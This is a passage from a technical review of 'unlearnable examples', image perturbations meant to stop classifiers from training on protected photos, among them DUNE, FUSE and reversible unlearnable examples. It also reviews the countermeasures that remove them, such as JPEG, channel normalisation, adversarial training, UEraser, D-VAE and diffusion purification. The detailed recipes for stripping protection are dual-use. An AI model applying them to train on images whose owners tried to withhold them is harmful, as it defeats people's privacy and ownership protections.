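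A protector could therefore already resist JPEG-10 and greyscale in 2023 by accepting more visible noise. Liu and colleagues expected that better-designed perturbations would eventually defeat their countermeasure.

### Optimising for quality 75

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (a different team from DUNE's), has a much easier target. The goal was to publish a dataset that only authorised users could train on. Every image in a class carries the same pattern, which authorised users receive privately and subtract. The images also carry an invisible watermark to prove ownership.

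To find the patterns, the protector alternates between training a surrogate on the protected images and adjusting the noise. The adjustment minimises

$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p=F\big(C(x_i+\delta_i)\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $j$ and $C$ is a differentiable JPEG at quality 75. The protector then averages the noise over each class to get a single pattern.

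The paper explains the formula as reducing the information that the network's output carries about the picture. But for a single image, the expression is smallest when the surrogate assigns all its probability to one class. That class will usually be the correct one, because the surrogate was trained on the true labels, so in practice the method seems close to error-minimising noise, except that the adjustment doesn't use the label.

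The JPEG tests used CIFAR-10. Judging by the paper's settings, they limited the noise to 4 levels, because the team considered noise of 8 levels visible. For the older methods, the table uses the versions with one pattern per class.

| Training images | JPEG quality | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV2 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75 | 92.14 | 88.61 | 83.13 | 85.52 | 92.28 | 88.34 |
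| Error-maximising noise | 75 | 46.35 | 53.07 | 46.82 | 75.07 | 43.26 | 52.91 |
| Error-minimising noise | 75 | 56.62 | 45.12 | 39.77 | 51.77 | 53.41 | 49.34 |
| Noise aimed at a wrong class | 75 | 63.12 | 60.26 | 71.14 | 84.26 | 60.58 | 67.87 |
| New method, without JPEG in the search | 75 | 69.24 | 62.60 | 53.70 | 64.87 | 67.26 | 63.53 |
| New method, with JPEG in the search | 75 | 35.25 | 38.80 | 39.09 | 50.57 | 31.88 | 39.12 |
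| New method, with JPEG in the search | 85 | 44.42 | 39.76 | 36.09 | 48.74 | 38.54 | 41.51 |
| New method, with JPEG in the search | None | 10.05 | 12.24 | 11.06 | 15.60 | 10.05 | 11.80 |

Including JPEG in the search lowered average accuracy after compression from 63.53 to 39.12 per cent. It did not weaken the noise on uncompressed images, where the version without JPEG averaged 11.45 per cent. This is the clearest evidence so far that optimising through JPEG can help within a small budget. The advantage over the best older method is only about 10 points, because without JPEG in the search the new noise was more fragile than error-minimising noise.

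Average accuracy at each of the two quality factors was more than three times the 11.80 per cent on uncompressed images, so compression that few people would notice in a photograph still removed a substantial part of the protection. Wang, Tian and colleagues write that accuracy did not vary significantly between quality factors or without compression, but only the averages for the two quality factors were similar.

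The team tested only qualities 75 and 85 and no compression, so the results don't show what an exploiter could achieve with JPEG-10. The rounding calculation suggests that the noise would be much more constrained at that quality. With a budget of 4 levels, it could raise as many as 26 brightness coefficients from zero together at quality 75, but only one at quality 10. As earlier sections explained, some of a class-wide pattern could still survive as a shift in the average, so only a training experiment could show how much JPEG-10 would help an exploiter.

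The results at quality 85 weakly suggest the specialisation that Shin and Song saw. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 35 to 44 per cent with milder compression, although milder rounding should preserve more of the noise. DenseNet-121's accuracy also rose, while that of MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet fell slightly.

### Noise at every frequency

FUSE (full-spectrum unlearnable examples via spectral equalization), by Cai and colleagues, tries to make the coarse and fine parts of the noise each sufficient to spoil training, so that an exploiter who removes one part would still face the other. Cai and colleagues did not include JPEG in the search.

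The noise comes from a small generator network, which takes an image and produces a perturbation of at most 8 levels. The protector trains it in alternation with a surrogate. In each round, the surrogate first trains for ten steps on the protected images. The generator then learns from four measurements of each image:

1. The protector converts the protected image into frequencies with a Fourier transform, sets a randomly chosen band of neighbouring frequencies to zero, and converts the result back. The surrogate's loss on the true label should be low for this damaged image. Because the missing band changes every time, the noise cannot rely on any one part of the spectrum.
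2. An entropy term rewards noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies.
3. The protector splits the image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. The surrogate should make the same prediction from the low part as from the high part.
4. A similarity term compares each part with the same part of the clean image. It discourages the noise from distorting the high frequencies much more or less than the low ones.

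Cai and colleagues call the last two cross-band guidance. The entropy term treats the noise's energy as a probability distribution over frequencies. If $P(u,v)$ is the share of energy at frequency $(u,v)$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

and the search tries to make it large. It is zero when all the energy sits at one frequency and greatest when every frequency has an equal share. The other terms keep the result from becoming plain white noise, which would say nothing about the label.

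To measure what each component contributed, they left out one at a time and trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images.

| Version of FUSE | No filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.41 | 10.13 |
| Without random removal of bands | 11.13 | 57.35 |
| Without the entropy term | 10.79 | 15.13 |
| Without cross-band guidance | 11.50 | 17.00 |

All four versions protected unfiltered images about equally well. Under the low-pass filter, accuracy stayed at chance for the complete method but rose to 57.35 per cent without the random removal of bands. That component accounts for most of the resistance to filtering. Cai and colleagues explain that without it, the shortcut ends up in the high frequencies, where a filter can remove it.

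The JPEG results are less favourable. In this test the exploiter combined JPEG with the low-pass filter. The table compares FUSE with provably unlearnable examples (PUE), the older method that did best at low JPEG quality.

| JPEG quality, with filter | Unprotected | PUE | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87.90 | 23.76 | 10.98 |
| 70 | 87.25 | 27.40 | 18.90 |
| 50 | 86.09 | 31.73 | 25.41 |
| 30 | 85.05 | 43.78 | 31.60 |
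| 20 | 84.40 | 45.99 | 35.16 |
| 10 | 82.24 | 54.84 | 54.56 |

On CIFAR-10, FUSE keeps accuracy near random guessing at JPEG quality 90 (10.98 per cent) and arguably at quality 80 (12.87 per cent), although Cai and colleagues write that it does so across a wide range of qualities. Accuracy is two and a half times chance by quality 50 and 54.56 per cent at quality 10. FUSE clearly improves on PUE at most settings, but the two are level at quality 10.

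The filter barely weakens FUSE. Even when Cai and colleagues cut the budget from 8 levels to 2, accuracy under the filter alone was only 15.53 per cent. Most of the damage at low quality must therefore come from what JPEG does to the frequencies the filter leaves in place. Removing a random band during the search prepares the noise for the loss of some frequencies, but JPEG also rounds the ones that remain.

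Spreading the noise's energy widely may even be a disadvantage when rounding is coarse. As shown earlier, noise spread evenly over a block's frequencies is too weak at JPEG-10 to lift any coefficient from zero. A protector preparing for JPEG-10 would do better to concentrate the noise on a few low-frequency coefficients. The largest rise in accuracy for FUSE comes between qualities 20 and 10, where the number of coefficients that noise can lift from zero at once falls from twelve to four.

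The claim holds up much better on larger images. On the first hundred classes of ImageNet, accuracy with FUSE was between 2.80 and 9.50 per cent across all nine quality factors, including 5.70 per cent at quality 10, compared with 54.60 to 62.30 per cent for unprotected images. Chance is 1 per cent, so the networks had learned something, but very little. JPEG also removed less of the protection from several older methods on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Part of the noise may vary slowly enough across a large picture to change mainly the averages of the blocks, which would help it survive compression. Cai and colleagues did not measure this, and their ImageNet table includes no other protection methods.

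### A colour shift for each class

Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced DUNE in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. In their CIFAR-10 tests, DUNE gave trained models the lowest accuracy of any method after JPEG-10 compression. It adds two kinds of perturbation to each image. Both push the image towards the class three places further along the list of labels, so all images of one class move towards the same wrong class.

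The first part is ordinary noise of at most 8 levels. The protector computes it in 30 small steps, much as Fowl and colleagues compute noise aimed at a wrong class. DUNE averages the gradients of five copies of a ResNet-18, saved at different points in its training, instead of using a single surrogate.

The second part adds a separate constant to the red, green and blue values of an image. Every image in a class gets the same three constants, so CIFAR-10 needs only 30 numbers. The protector finds them with particle swarm optimisation, which doesn't use gradients. Ten candidate shifts start at random values, and over ten rounds each moves towards the best settings found so far. The search scores each candidate by how well it pushes a sample of 1,000 images towards the wrong class, with a penalty if the images change too much.

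A constant shift is almost ideal for surviving JPEG. Unless it pushes pixels to the limits of black or white, it changes only one of each block's 64 coefficients, the one that stores the block's average. Halving the resolution of the colour channels does not affect it. JPEG-10 rounds this coefficient to multiples of 80 in brightness and 85 in colour, but its values in real pictures spread over many such steps, so the shift, averaged over a class, survives rounding almost perfectly.

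On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on DUNE images scored 13.26 per cent without a countermeasure and 28.88 per cent after JPEG compression. A VGG-19 scored 29.31 per cent after compression. On the first hundred classes of ImageNet, JPEG raised the score only from 6.78 to 7.93 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified the source of this resistance by testing DUNE's parts separately on CIFAR-10.

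| Parts of DUNE used, ResNet-18 | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, one surrogate | 28.59 | 18.68 | 80.66 |
| Noise only, five surrogates | 12.77 | 9.82 | 80.65 |
| Colour shift only, one surrogate | 32.41 | 70.93 | 47.25 |
| Colour shift only, five surrogates | 20.70 | 64.44 | 31.93 |
| Both, one surrogate | 26.28 | 17.99 | 42.54 |
| Both, five surrogates | 12.54 | 11.85 | 31.18 |

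After JPEG, accuracy with the noise alone was about 81 per cent, as with most older methods, and extra surrogates made no difference. The colour shift alone held accuracy to 47.25 per cent with one surrogate and 31.93 per cent with five. Adding the noise to the five-surrogate version lowered this only to 31.18 per cent, so nearly all the resistance to JPEG comes from the colour shift. The noise helps against greyscale conversion, which removes much of the colour shift's effect but not the noise's. The combination therefore resists either JPEG or greyscale alone.

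Evening out each image's colour channels before applying JPEG weakens DUNE considerably, as one would expect if the colour shift provides its resistance to compression.

### Why the comparison with DUNE is uneven

The limit of 8 levels applies only to DUNE's noise. For the colour shift, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use three scores that compare the changed image with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared change per pixel value, while SSIM and LPIPS are designed to measure how different the images look. The penalty starts when PSNR falls below 20, SSIM falls below 0.80 or LPIPS rises above 0.03.

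A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical change of

$$255\times10^{-20/20}=25.5$$

levels, more than three times the usual budget. The starting candidates for the shift also range up to 25.5 levels in either direction. The shifts that the search settled on may be smaller, because the LPIPS limit could take effect first, and the paper does not list their sizes. The limits are also penalties rather than strict bounds, so the search may exceed them if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

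Most of the methods that DUNE outperformed make much smaller changes to the image. LSP changes each value by about 4.6 levels. The average PSNR that Cai and colleagues report for FUSE, 39.35, corresponds to a typical change of under 3 levels. Only CUDA's blur makes changes at least as large as DUNE's, and CUDA came second to DUNE in the JPEG test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the resistance comes from combining two independent kinds of perturbation, not merely from adding a low-frequency one. As evidence, they replaced the colour shift with noise that is constant within large regions of the image, and accuracy after JPEG was about 81 per cent. This comparison would be convincing if the region noise had been as strong as the colour shift, but the paper does not give its strength. The adapted version of LSP suggests that strength is the simpler explanation. It also consisted of flat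 areas that JPEG should preserve, but at about 4.6 levels it gave almost no protection even on uncompressed images.

A colour shift should arguably be judged differently from noise, because a slight tint over a whole photograph can look like a change in lighting or camera settings. A viewer may therefore mind 15 levels of tint less than 15 levels of speckle. Someone posting holiday pictures might accept the tint, while a photographer or a museum selling accurate reproductions probably would not. In either case, the limit of 8 levels no longer describes what the viewer sees.

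Two further experiments would make the comparison fairer. One would keep DUNE's combined change within 8 levels. Perturbation-Induced Linearization applied this limit to CUDA, which then lost nearly all its protection. The other would optimise error-minimising noise to survive JPEG and greyscale under the same similarity limits as DUNE. Error-minimising noise with 16 levels had already held accuracy after JPEG-10 to 28.94 per cent in 2023, almost exactly DUNE's result.

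## Other ways to clean protected images, and who moves last

When JPEG alone fails, the exploiter can combine it with another treatment. DUNE resists JPEG because it adds a constant colour shift to every image in a class, on top of ordinary noise. When Wang and colleagues evened out each image's colour channels before compressing it, a ResNet-18 trained on the images reached 67.97 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.88 per cent with JPEG alone.

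Normalising a channel usually means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the protector has added a constant $c$ to every red value, the average red value also rises by $c$, and the subtraction cancels it:

$$(x+c)-\overline{(x+c)}=x-\bar x.$$

The exploiter doesn't need to know $c$, and JPEG then removes most of DUNE's noise. Accuracy is still about 13 points below the 80.65 per cent that JPEG gave against the noise without the colour shift. Clipping may partly explain this. A value of 250 can only rise to 255, so very bright areas do not receive the full shift, and subtracting the average does not cancel it exactly.

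A similar treatment, LAB whitening followed by JPEG, gave 56.69 per cent. LAB describes each pixel by its lightness and two colour values. Whitening rescales the channels and removes the correlations between them. The conversion to LAB is not linear, so a constant shift in red, green and blue becomes a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. That could explain why this treatment worked less well.

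Wang and colleagues also tried masking the colour shift with random colour shifts and noise, but accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Random shifts average out over a class's images and leave the shift they share, whereas normalisation removes that shift from each image.

### Countermeasures that change the training

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes that raise its loss, needs only the protected images and their labels. If the protector changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the clean original lies within 8 levels of the protected image. Adversarial training should therefore work, because a network that correctly labels every image within that distance also labels the original correctly.

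Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, tested adversarial training on eight protection methods. (A different Yu and colleagues developed LSP.) Accuracy averaged 84 per cent for seven of the methods, but was only 9 per cent for the one-pixel method, which changes its pixel by far more than 8 levels. The 8-level limit also explains DUNE's resistance. Adversarial training gave 77.50 per cent accuracy against DUNE's noise alone, but only 28.96 per cent against its colour shift alone, which can exceed 8 levels.

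The method took 229 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and it lowered accuracy on unprotected images from 94.57 to 85.17 per cent.

The exploiter also has to choose how large a change to train against. Zhu, Yu and Gao, in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, varied the size on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise of 8 levels. Accuracy was 10 per cent when they trained against changes of 2 levels, 70 per cent at 4 and 77 per cent at 6, then fell to 62 per cent at 16. REM, the variant designed to withstand adversarial training, held accuracy to 46 per cent at 4 levels, but at 6 accuracy was again 77 per cent.

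They also proved that a protector with four times the trainer's budget $\varepsilon$ can keep the classes linearly separable whatever changes the trainer makes within that budget. The theorem requires

$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an image, $N$ the number of images, $C$ the number of classes, and $\varepsilon$ is on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 this means an $\varepsilon$ of at least 48 levels, and so a protective change of more than 190 levels, which would ruin the picture. Zhu and colleagues present their CIFAR-10 results as confirming the theorem, but it does not cover budgets that small. It is more relevant to large images. With 130,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels in a hundred classes, $\varepsilon$ could be about 8 levels and the protective change about 31.

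Adversarial augmentation replaces these small changes with large but natural-looking ones. *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called UEraser, which needs no clean images. It varies the brightness of an image in random cloud-like patterns, shuffles its colour channels, and applies one further random change, such as a rotation. For the first 50 of the 200 passes through the data, it makes five altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. After that, it makes only one version per image to save time.

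UEraser reached 93.38 per cent accuracy against error-minimising noise, compared with 94.78 per cent for ordinary training on clean images. When Qin and colleagues kept making five versions of each image throughout a longer run of 300 passes, accuracy was 95.24 per cent, so the noise no longer had any measurable effect. To test whether a protector could adapt, they also computed error-minimising noise through the same augmentations, but the best adapted noise lowered accuracy with UEraser only to 89.07 per cent. The random changes are so varied and large that a perturbation of 8 levels can hardly remain effective under all of them.

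Other teams had less success with UEraser. Yu and colleagues got 67 per cent accuracy against error-minimising noise. They found that accuracy often rose during the first phase and then fell when the augmentation became milder, because the network went back to relying on the shortcut. In tests by Wang and colleagues, UEraser reached 82 per cent against error-minimising noise but only 43 per cent against REM, for which Qin and colleagues had reported 91. With a VGG-19 trained on LSP images, the standard deviation over three runs was 40 points, so an exploiter could get a good model or a useless one from the same procedure.

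UEraser also produced the best result against DUNE on larger images. It raised accuracy only to 19.55 per cent on CIFAR-10, but on a hundred ImageNet classes it raised accuracy from 6.78 to 49.22 per cent, while JPEG reached only 7.93 per cent. In the same ImageNet test, UEraser gave between 50 and 53 per cent against the four older methods, so DUNE offered almost no extra protection against it. Wang and colleagues stress that DUNE had the lowest average accuracy over all countermeasures, but an exploiter can choose the countermeasure that works best.

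Zhu and colleagues propose a method that resembles adversarial training but needs less computation. They compute the adversarial changes once, on a two-layer network, and add them to the images. They then train the real network with random crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale conversion. Accuracy was 88.01 per cent against error-minimising noise but 61.19 per cent against error-maximising noise.

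### Countermeasures that clean the images first

Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from the finding that many perturbations are linearly separable. The exploiter trains a linear classifier on the protected images. Its weights form one pattern per class, and these patterns should resemble the perturbations. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the patterns, the cleaned image is

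$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

For CIFAR-10 this removes at most 10 of an image's 3,072 dimensions, so nearly all of the picture remains. The exploiter needs no clean images, and training a linear classifier takes little compute. Wang and colleagues used this technique to reach 88 to 90 per cent accuracy against four protections that use simple patterns, including LSP, but only 30 per cent against REM, whose noise differs more from image to image.

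Projection raised accuracy to only 12.81 per cent against DUNE, although a linear classifier can find patterns like the colour shift. This is probably because DUNE's noise remained, since the noise alone had held accuracy to 12.77 per cent. Projection followed by JPEG might remove both parts, but Wang and colleagues did not report that combination.

A rate-constrained autoencoder learns to compress the particular images it receives. An encoder network reduces each image to a short description, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. The constraint limits how much information the description can hold by penalising it when the distribution of its numbers differs too much from a standard normal distribution.

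Yu and colleagues argue that this limit affects shortcuts more than ordinary picture content. Suppose that a feature takes values around $-\delta$ in one class and $+\delta$ in another, with a spread of $\sigma$ within each class. After rescaling, its divergence from a standard normal distribution is at most

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2),\qquad r=\frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

and at least that amount minus $\ln 2$. A feature that barely separates the classes, with $r=1$, has a divergence of at most 0.35. A good shortcut with $r=10$ has at least 1.6, so the constraint forces the encoder to blur it. The proof covers a simplified case with two classes, but the experiments agree with it.

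Their method, D-VAE, uses such an autoencoder in two stages. The first sets the limit so tight that the reconstruction is poor and most of the perturbation ends up in the difference between the input image and the reconstruction. A second decoder, which also receives the class label, learns to predict that difference, and the exploiter subtracts the prediction from the image. The second stage repeats this with a looser limit and keeps the reconstruction as the cleaned image.

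Across eight protection methods, D-VAE brought accuracy to 90 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for JPEG at quality 10. D-VAE also damages images far less. At quality 70, where JPEG changes the images about as much as D-VAE does, JPEG averaged 56 per cent. D-VAE needs no clean images, and the whole process, including classifier training, took 41 minutes.

D-VAE also worked on larger images. On a hundred ImageNet classes, accuracy was between 73 and 77 per cent for all four methods tested, compared with 80.52 per cent for untreated clean images. The paper's JPEG figures for REM and LSP on ImageNet are identical to its CIFAR-100 figures, presumably by mistake, so they can't be used for comparison. D-VAE did less well in tests by Wang and colleagues, reaching 71 to 75 per cent on three older methods for which Yu and colleagues had reported 86 to 91 per cent.

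In diffusion purification, the exploiter adds enough random noise to an image to mask the perturbation. A trained model then removes the noise step by step, filling in what pictures of that kind normally contain. Unlike the countermeasures described so far, this one needs clean images to train the model. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, a version called AVATAR averaged 85 per cent using a model trained on the clean CIFAR-10 images, but an exploiter who already had those images would not need the protected ones. A model trained on other public photographs would be a more realistic test.

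ECLIPSE, a later diffusion method, gave 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on ten of the twelve older protection methods that Wang and colleagues tested, slightly more than JPEG. Against DUNE it reached 57.49 per cent, while AVATAR reached 26.73. DUNE's colour shift is hard to mask with random noise because the noise averages out over an image. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels in every pixel changes the average colour of a CIFAR-10 image by only about $50/\sqrt{1024}\approx1.6$ levels. The diffusion model is also unlikely to correct a slight tint, since many real photographs have one.

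### Learning from pairs of images

Cleaning protected images is much easier for an exploiter who has examples of the same image before and after protection. *BridgePure* (2024) considers protection services that perturb any image a user submits. An exploiter could get before-and-after pairs by submitting its own pictures, without knowing how the service works. *BridgePure* trains a diffusion bridge, a model that learns to turn a protected image into its clean counterpart. A small number of pairs was enough to get around the protection for both classifiers and image generators.

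The published results use the best settings found in a limited number of trials, and different protection methods needed different settings. This is less of a problem for the exploiter than with other countermeasures, because the pairs already include clean images on which to compare settings. *BridgePure* suggests that services check whether a user owns the images. This would stop people from submitting other people's photographs, but not from submitting new ones they take themselves.

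DUNE may be particularly vulnerable to this, although it appeared after *BridgePure*. The difference in average colour between the two images in a single pair would roughly reveal the colour shift for the whole class. A protector could prevent this by using new shifts for each collection of images.

### How well FUSE resists

Cai and colleagues tested FUSE, which makes noise effective at every frequency, against several of these countermeasures on CIFAR-10, and most of the countermeasures failed. The table compares their results with those of Wang and colleagues for DUNE and three older methods. Figures are clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18, in per cent, and a dash means the team reported no result.

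| Countermeasure | Error-minimising | REM | LSP | DUNE | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 78.91 | 80.99 | 79.50 | 28.88 | 54.56 (JPEG-10 with low-pass filter) |
| Channel normalisation, then JPEG | 79.51 | 80.91 | 79.22 | 67.97 | – |
| LAB whitening, then JPEG | 79.33 | 81.28 | 79.31 | 56.69 | – |
| Adversarial training | 69.72 | 59.12 | 81.19 | 24.96 | 10.80 |
| UEraser | 82.08 | 43.34 | 85.93 | 19.55 | – |
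| Two-layer noise and augmentation | 83.55 | 74.25 | 78.79 | 11.49 | 25.07 |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37 | 30.18 | 89.73 | 12.81 | 10.50 |
| D-VAE | 75.44 | 70.85 | 72.93 | 39.84 | 12.23 |
| AVATAR (diffusion) | 82.15 | 87.16 | 85.62 | 26.73 | – |
| ECLIPSE (diffusion) | 82.07 | 82.05 | 84.58 | 57.49 | – |

Models trained on images protected by FUSE stay close to random guessing under adversarial training, projection and D-VAE. FUSE also keeps its noise within the usual limit of 8 levels, which DUNE exceeds. The most effective countermeasure in the paper is still harsh JPEG compression with a filter. If these results hold up, FUSE offers the strongest protection of any method with nearly invisible noise.

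However, Cai and colleagues seem to have copied some figures from earlier papers and run the countermeasures themselves only on FUSE. Their D-VAE figures for clean images and all four older methods match those of Yu and colleagues to the last digit, and two of their figures for the two-layer method match those of Zhu and colleagues. If a countermeasure worked less well when they ran it than when its inventors did, FUSE would look stronger. This is a realistic worry because D-VAE scored much lower when Wang and colleagues ran it.

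The result for adversarial training is also surprising. Training against changes of 8 levels should defeat any noise limited to 8 levels, if the network learns to label the changed images correctly. An accuracy of 10.80 per cent suggests either that the network never learned to do this or that the training used smaller changes. Cai and colleagues do not state the size of the changes. Their score for clean images, 84.99 per cent, is almost the same as the one Yu and colleagues got at 8 levels, which makes smaller changes less likely. The network's accuracy on the training images, before and after the adversarial changes, would help to show which explanation is right.

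The paper reports no test of diffusion purification, which is an important gap because ECLIPSE was one of the better countermeasures to DUNE. FUSE lacks a large colour shift that could survive the noise added during purification, but some of its own noise is coarse enough to survive strong filtering, so the outcome is hard to predict.

### Whether the exploiter has the last move

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that better perturbations cannot solve the underlying problem. They examined Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter portraits so that a face recognition system trained on them will misidentify the person in later, unaltered photographs. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads. Their argument runs as follows:

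1. People perturb a picture once, before they publish it, and cannot change the copies that others have already collected.
2. The perturbation must therefore work against every future model, including those whose makers have studied the perturbation.
3. The exploiter can keep the copies and wait for better methods.
4. If any later method succeeds, the picture loses its protection for good.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, because the protector cannot respond after the exploiter has the picture. They also show that an exploiter who is unaware of the tools can wait for ordinary progress in computer vision to make old perturbations useless.

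Once an image is published, protectors cannot change the copies that others have saved. They can use better perturbations, but only on new pictures. This is some help to a photographer whose latest work is the most valuable, but it does little to protect a person's face, because a few old portraits may be enough to recognise someone for years. Replacing an old picture online with a better-protected version could backfire, since anyone who kept the first copy could compare the two versions.

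The record so far supports the prediction that better cleaning methods will arrive. Models trained on REM-protected ImageNet images reached 72 per cent of the clean accuracy with greyscale in 2023 and 90 per cent with D-VAE in 2024, though the tests differed. Later countermeasures to CUDA also did much better than those its inventors had tried. DUNE and FUSE date from 2026, so exploiters have had little time to respond to them.

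Methods for learning from protected pictures will probably also improve, because a protected picture has to stay recognisable to people and so still contains the information that identifies the object. The protection works only because models trained with current methods learn the shortcut instead, and a later method may prevent this. This doesn't prove that every perturbation will fail, or show how soon, but a protector cannot rule out failure by making the noise stronger unless the noise makes the picture unusable.

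One objection is that the exploiter has to know which countermeasure to use. Someone who trains a model on protected images and tests it on others from the same set may not notice anything wrong, because the test images contain the same shortcuts and accuracy will be high. However, protected datasets are easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues found that a two-layer network could fit only 57 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but at least 97 per cent of the images protected by each of six methods. They did not test DUNE or FUSE, which came later.

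The exploiter may not need to identify the protection method either. Normalising the colour channels before JPEG changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on the six older methods that Wang and colleagues tested, so an exploiter could do it routinely in case the images carry a colour shift. Where treatments do differ, an exploiter can choose between them using a few clean, labelled images. With 100 test images, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 29 per cent from 68, and an exploiter could take and label that many photographs in a day.

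Cleaning also reduces accuracy and takes computing time, but for older perturbations both effects are now small. D-VAE lowers accuracy on unprotected CIFAR-10 images by only 1.3 points. It adds about 25 minutes to a 16-minute training run, but the exploiter can reuse the cleaned images for any number of models or pass them on to others. For the newest perturbations, the loss of accuracy is still large. The best result against DUNE on CIFAR-10 is 27 points below what a network achieves on clean images, and the best against FUSE is 40 points below. An exploiter who needs a good model now would probably look for other data.

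Delay can also make images less useful for training, which the argument about face recognition largely leaves out. A company that wants to train on this season's product photographs gains little from being able to clean them in three years, so even temporary protection could be useful. Someone building a face recognition database can wait, because the people in it will still have much the same faces.

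## Partly protected datasets and pretrained models

Most of the experiments so far assume that the protector has perturbed every training image and that the exploiter's network starts from random weights. Both assumptions help the protector. Someone who scrapes the web collects protected and ordinary images together, and often starts from a network pretrained on a large set of other images. Either difference can undo much of the protection without any compression.

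### When only some images carry the noise

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu and colleagues also perturbed randomly chosen shares of the CIFAR-10 training images and left the rest clean. The table gives the average accuracy over eleven of their twelve methods (they left out NTGA). They compressed the whole training set, including the clean images.

| Share of images protected | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG-10 |
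|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 92.4 | 85.4 |
| 40% | 93.2 | 91.9 | 84.9 |
| 80% | 89.0 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| 90% | 84.0 | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| 100% | 30.6 | 61.7 | 83.2 |

The last row is not quite comparable, because TensorClog had a budget of 8 levels in that row and 26 in the mixed sets, but this hardly affects the pattern. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy falls by only about 10 per cent when 80 per cent of the images are protected. Their figures show an average fall of less than 6 points at that share and 10.7 points at 90 per cent. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang repeated the test with eight methods and got larger average falls, about 9 points at 80 per cent and 15 at 90. In both papers, though, most of the accuracy loss appears only when no clean images remain.

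JPEG-10 is a poor choice for a partly protected dataset. With 80 per cent of the images protected, it lowered average accuracy from 89 to 84 per cent, presumably because it also removed detail from the clean images. An exploiter would do better to train on the images as they are, or to compress only those a detector flags.

### Why a few clean images are enough

A network trained on a mix of protected and unprotected images can learn to label the protected ones by their added pattern and the others by the object they show. Clean test images carry no pattern, so the network labels them by what it learned from the unprotected images.

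Liu, Chen and Zhang put this in terms of gradients. Let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on the clean and the protected images, $\alpha$ the protected share and $\eta$ the size of the training step. For a small step, the loss on the clean images changes by approximately

$$-\eta\Big[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2\Big].$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero. Training then lowers the clean loss as it would on the clean images alone, but with steps $1-\alpha$ times as large. With 80 per cent of the images protected, the steps are a fifth of the usual size.

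The theorem assumes that the gradients are perpendicular throughout training, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. Liu, Chen and Zhang compared the gradients of clean images with those of their protected versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before training, the similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods. For three of them it was close to 1 during the first two passes through the data, and it took about ten passes to come within 0.1 of zero for every method. Protected images can therefore push a network in much the same direction as clean ones early in training. The measurements come from networks trained on protected data, not on mixtures of protected and clean data.

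The reason protected images do so little harm later on may be simpler. Once the network has learned the pattern, its loss and gradient on these images are close to zero, so the images barely change its weights, whatever the direction of the gradient.

### Whether the protected images contributed anything

A protector may want to make the exploiter's model inaccurate, or only to keep particular images from improving it. If a model trained on a mix of protected and unprotected images is highly accurate, the first aim has failed, but the second may still have been met. Liu, Chen and Zhang define unlearnability by the second aim. If 70 per cent of the images are protected, a model trained on the whole dataset should perform the same as one trained only on the other 30 per cent.

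They made this comparison for their own method, PIL, which uses patterns from a linear classifier:

| Share protected | Clean share alone | Clean share plus PIL images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.83 | 92.33 |
| 50% | 87.69 | 89.73 |
| 90% | 68.78 | 74.81 |

The protected images helped slightly in every case. In the last row, 45,000 of them raised accuracy by 6 points. Liu, Chen and Zhang estimate that fewer than 5,000 additional clean images would have done the same, so a protected image helped less than a ninth as much as a clean one. PIL therefore came close to the second aim but failed at the first.

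This comparison matters most to someone who owns a small part of a large dataset. Their pictures could not noticeably change the model's overall accuracy even if the protection worked perfectly.

### Protecting a whole class

Protection works much better when it covers an entire class. Liu and colleagues perturbed all the automobile training images in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The table shows accuracy for the protected class.

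| Method | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 0.1 | 48.6 | 94.3 |
| REM | 0.8 | 34.4 | 90.4 |
| TAP | 0.0 | 0.1 | 93.9 |
| NTGA | 51.7 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| LSP | 67.3 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| Autoregressive noise | 97.7 | 97.6 | 94.6 |

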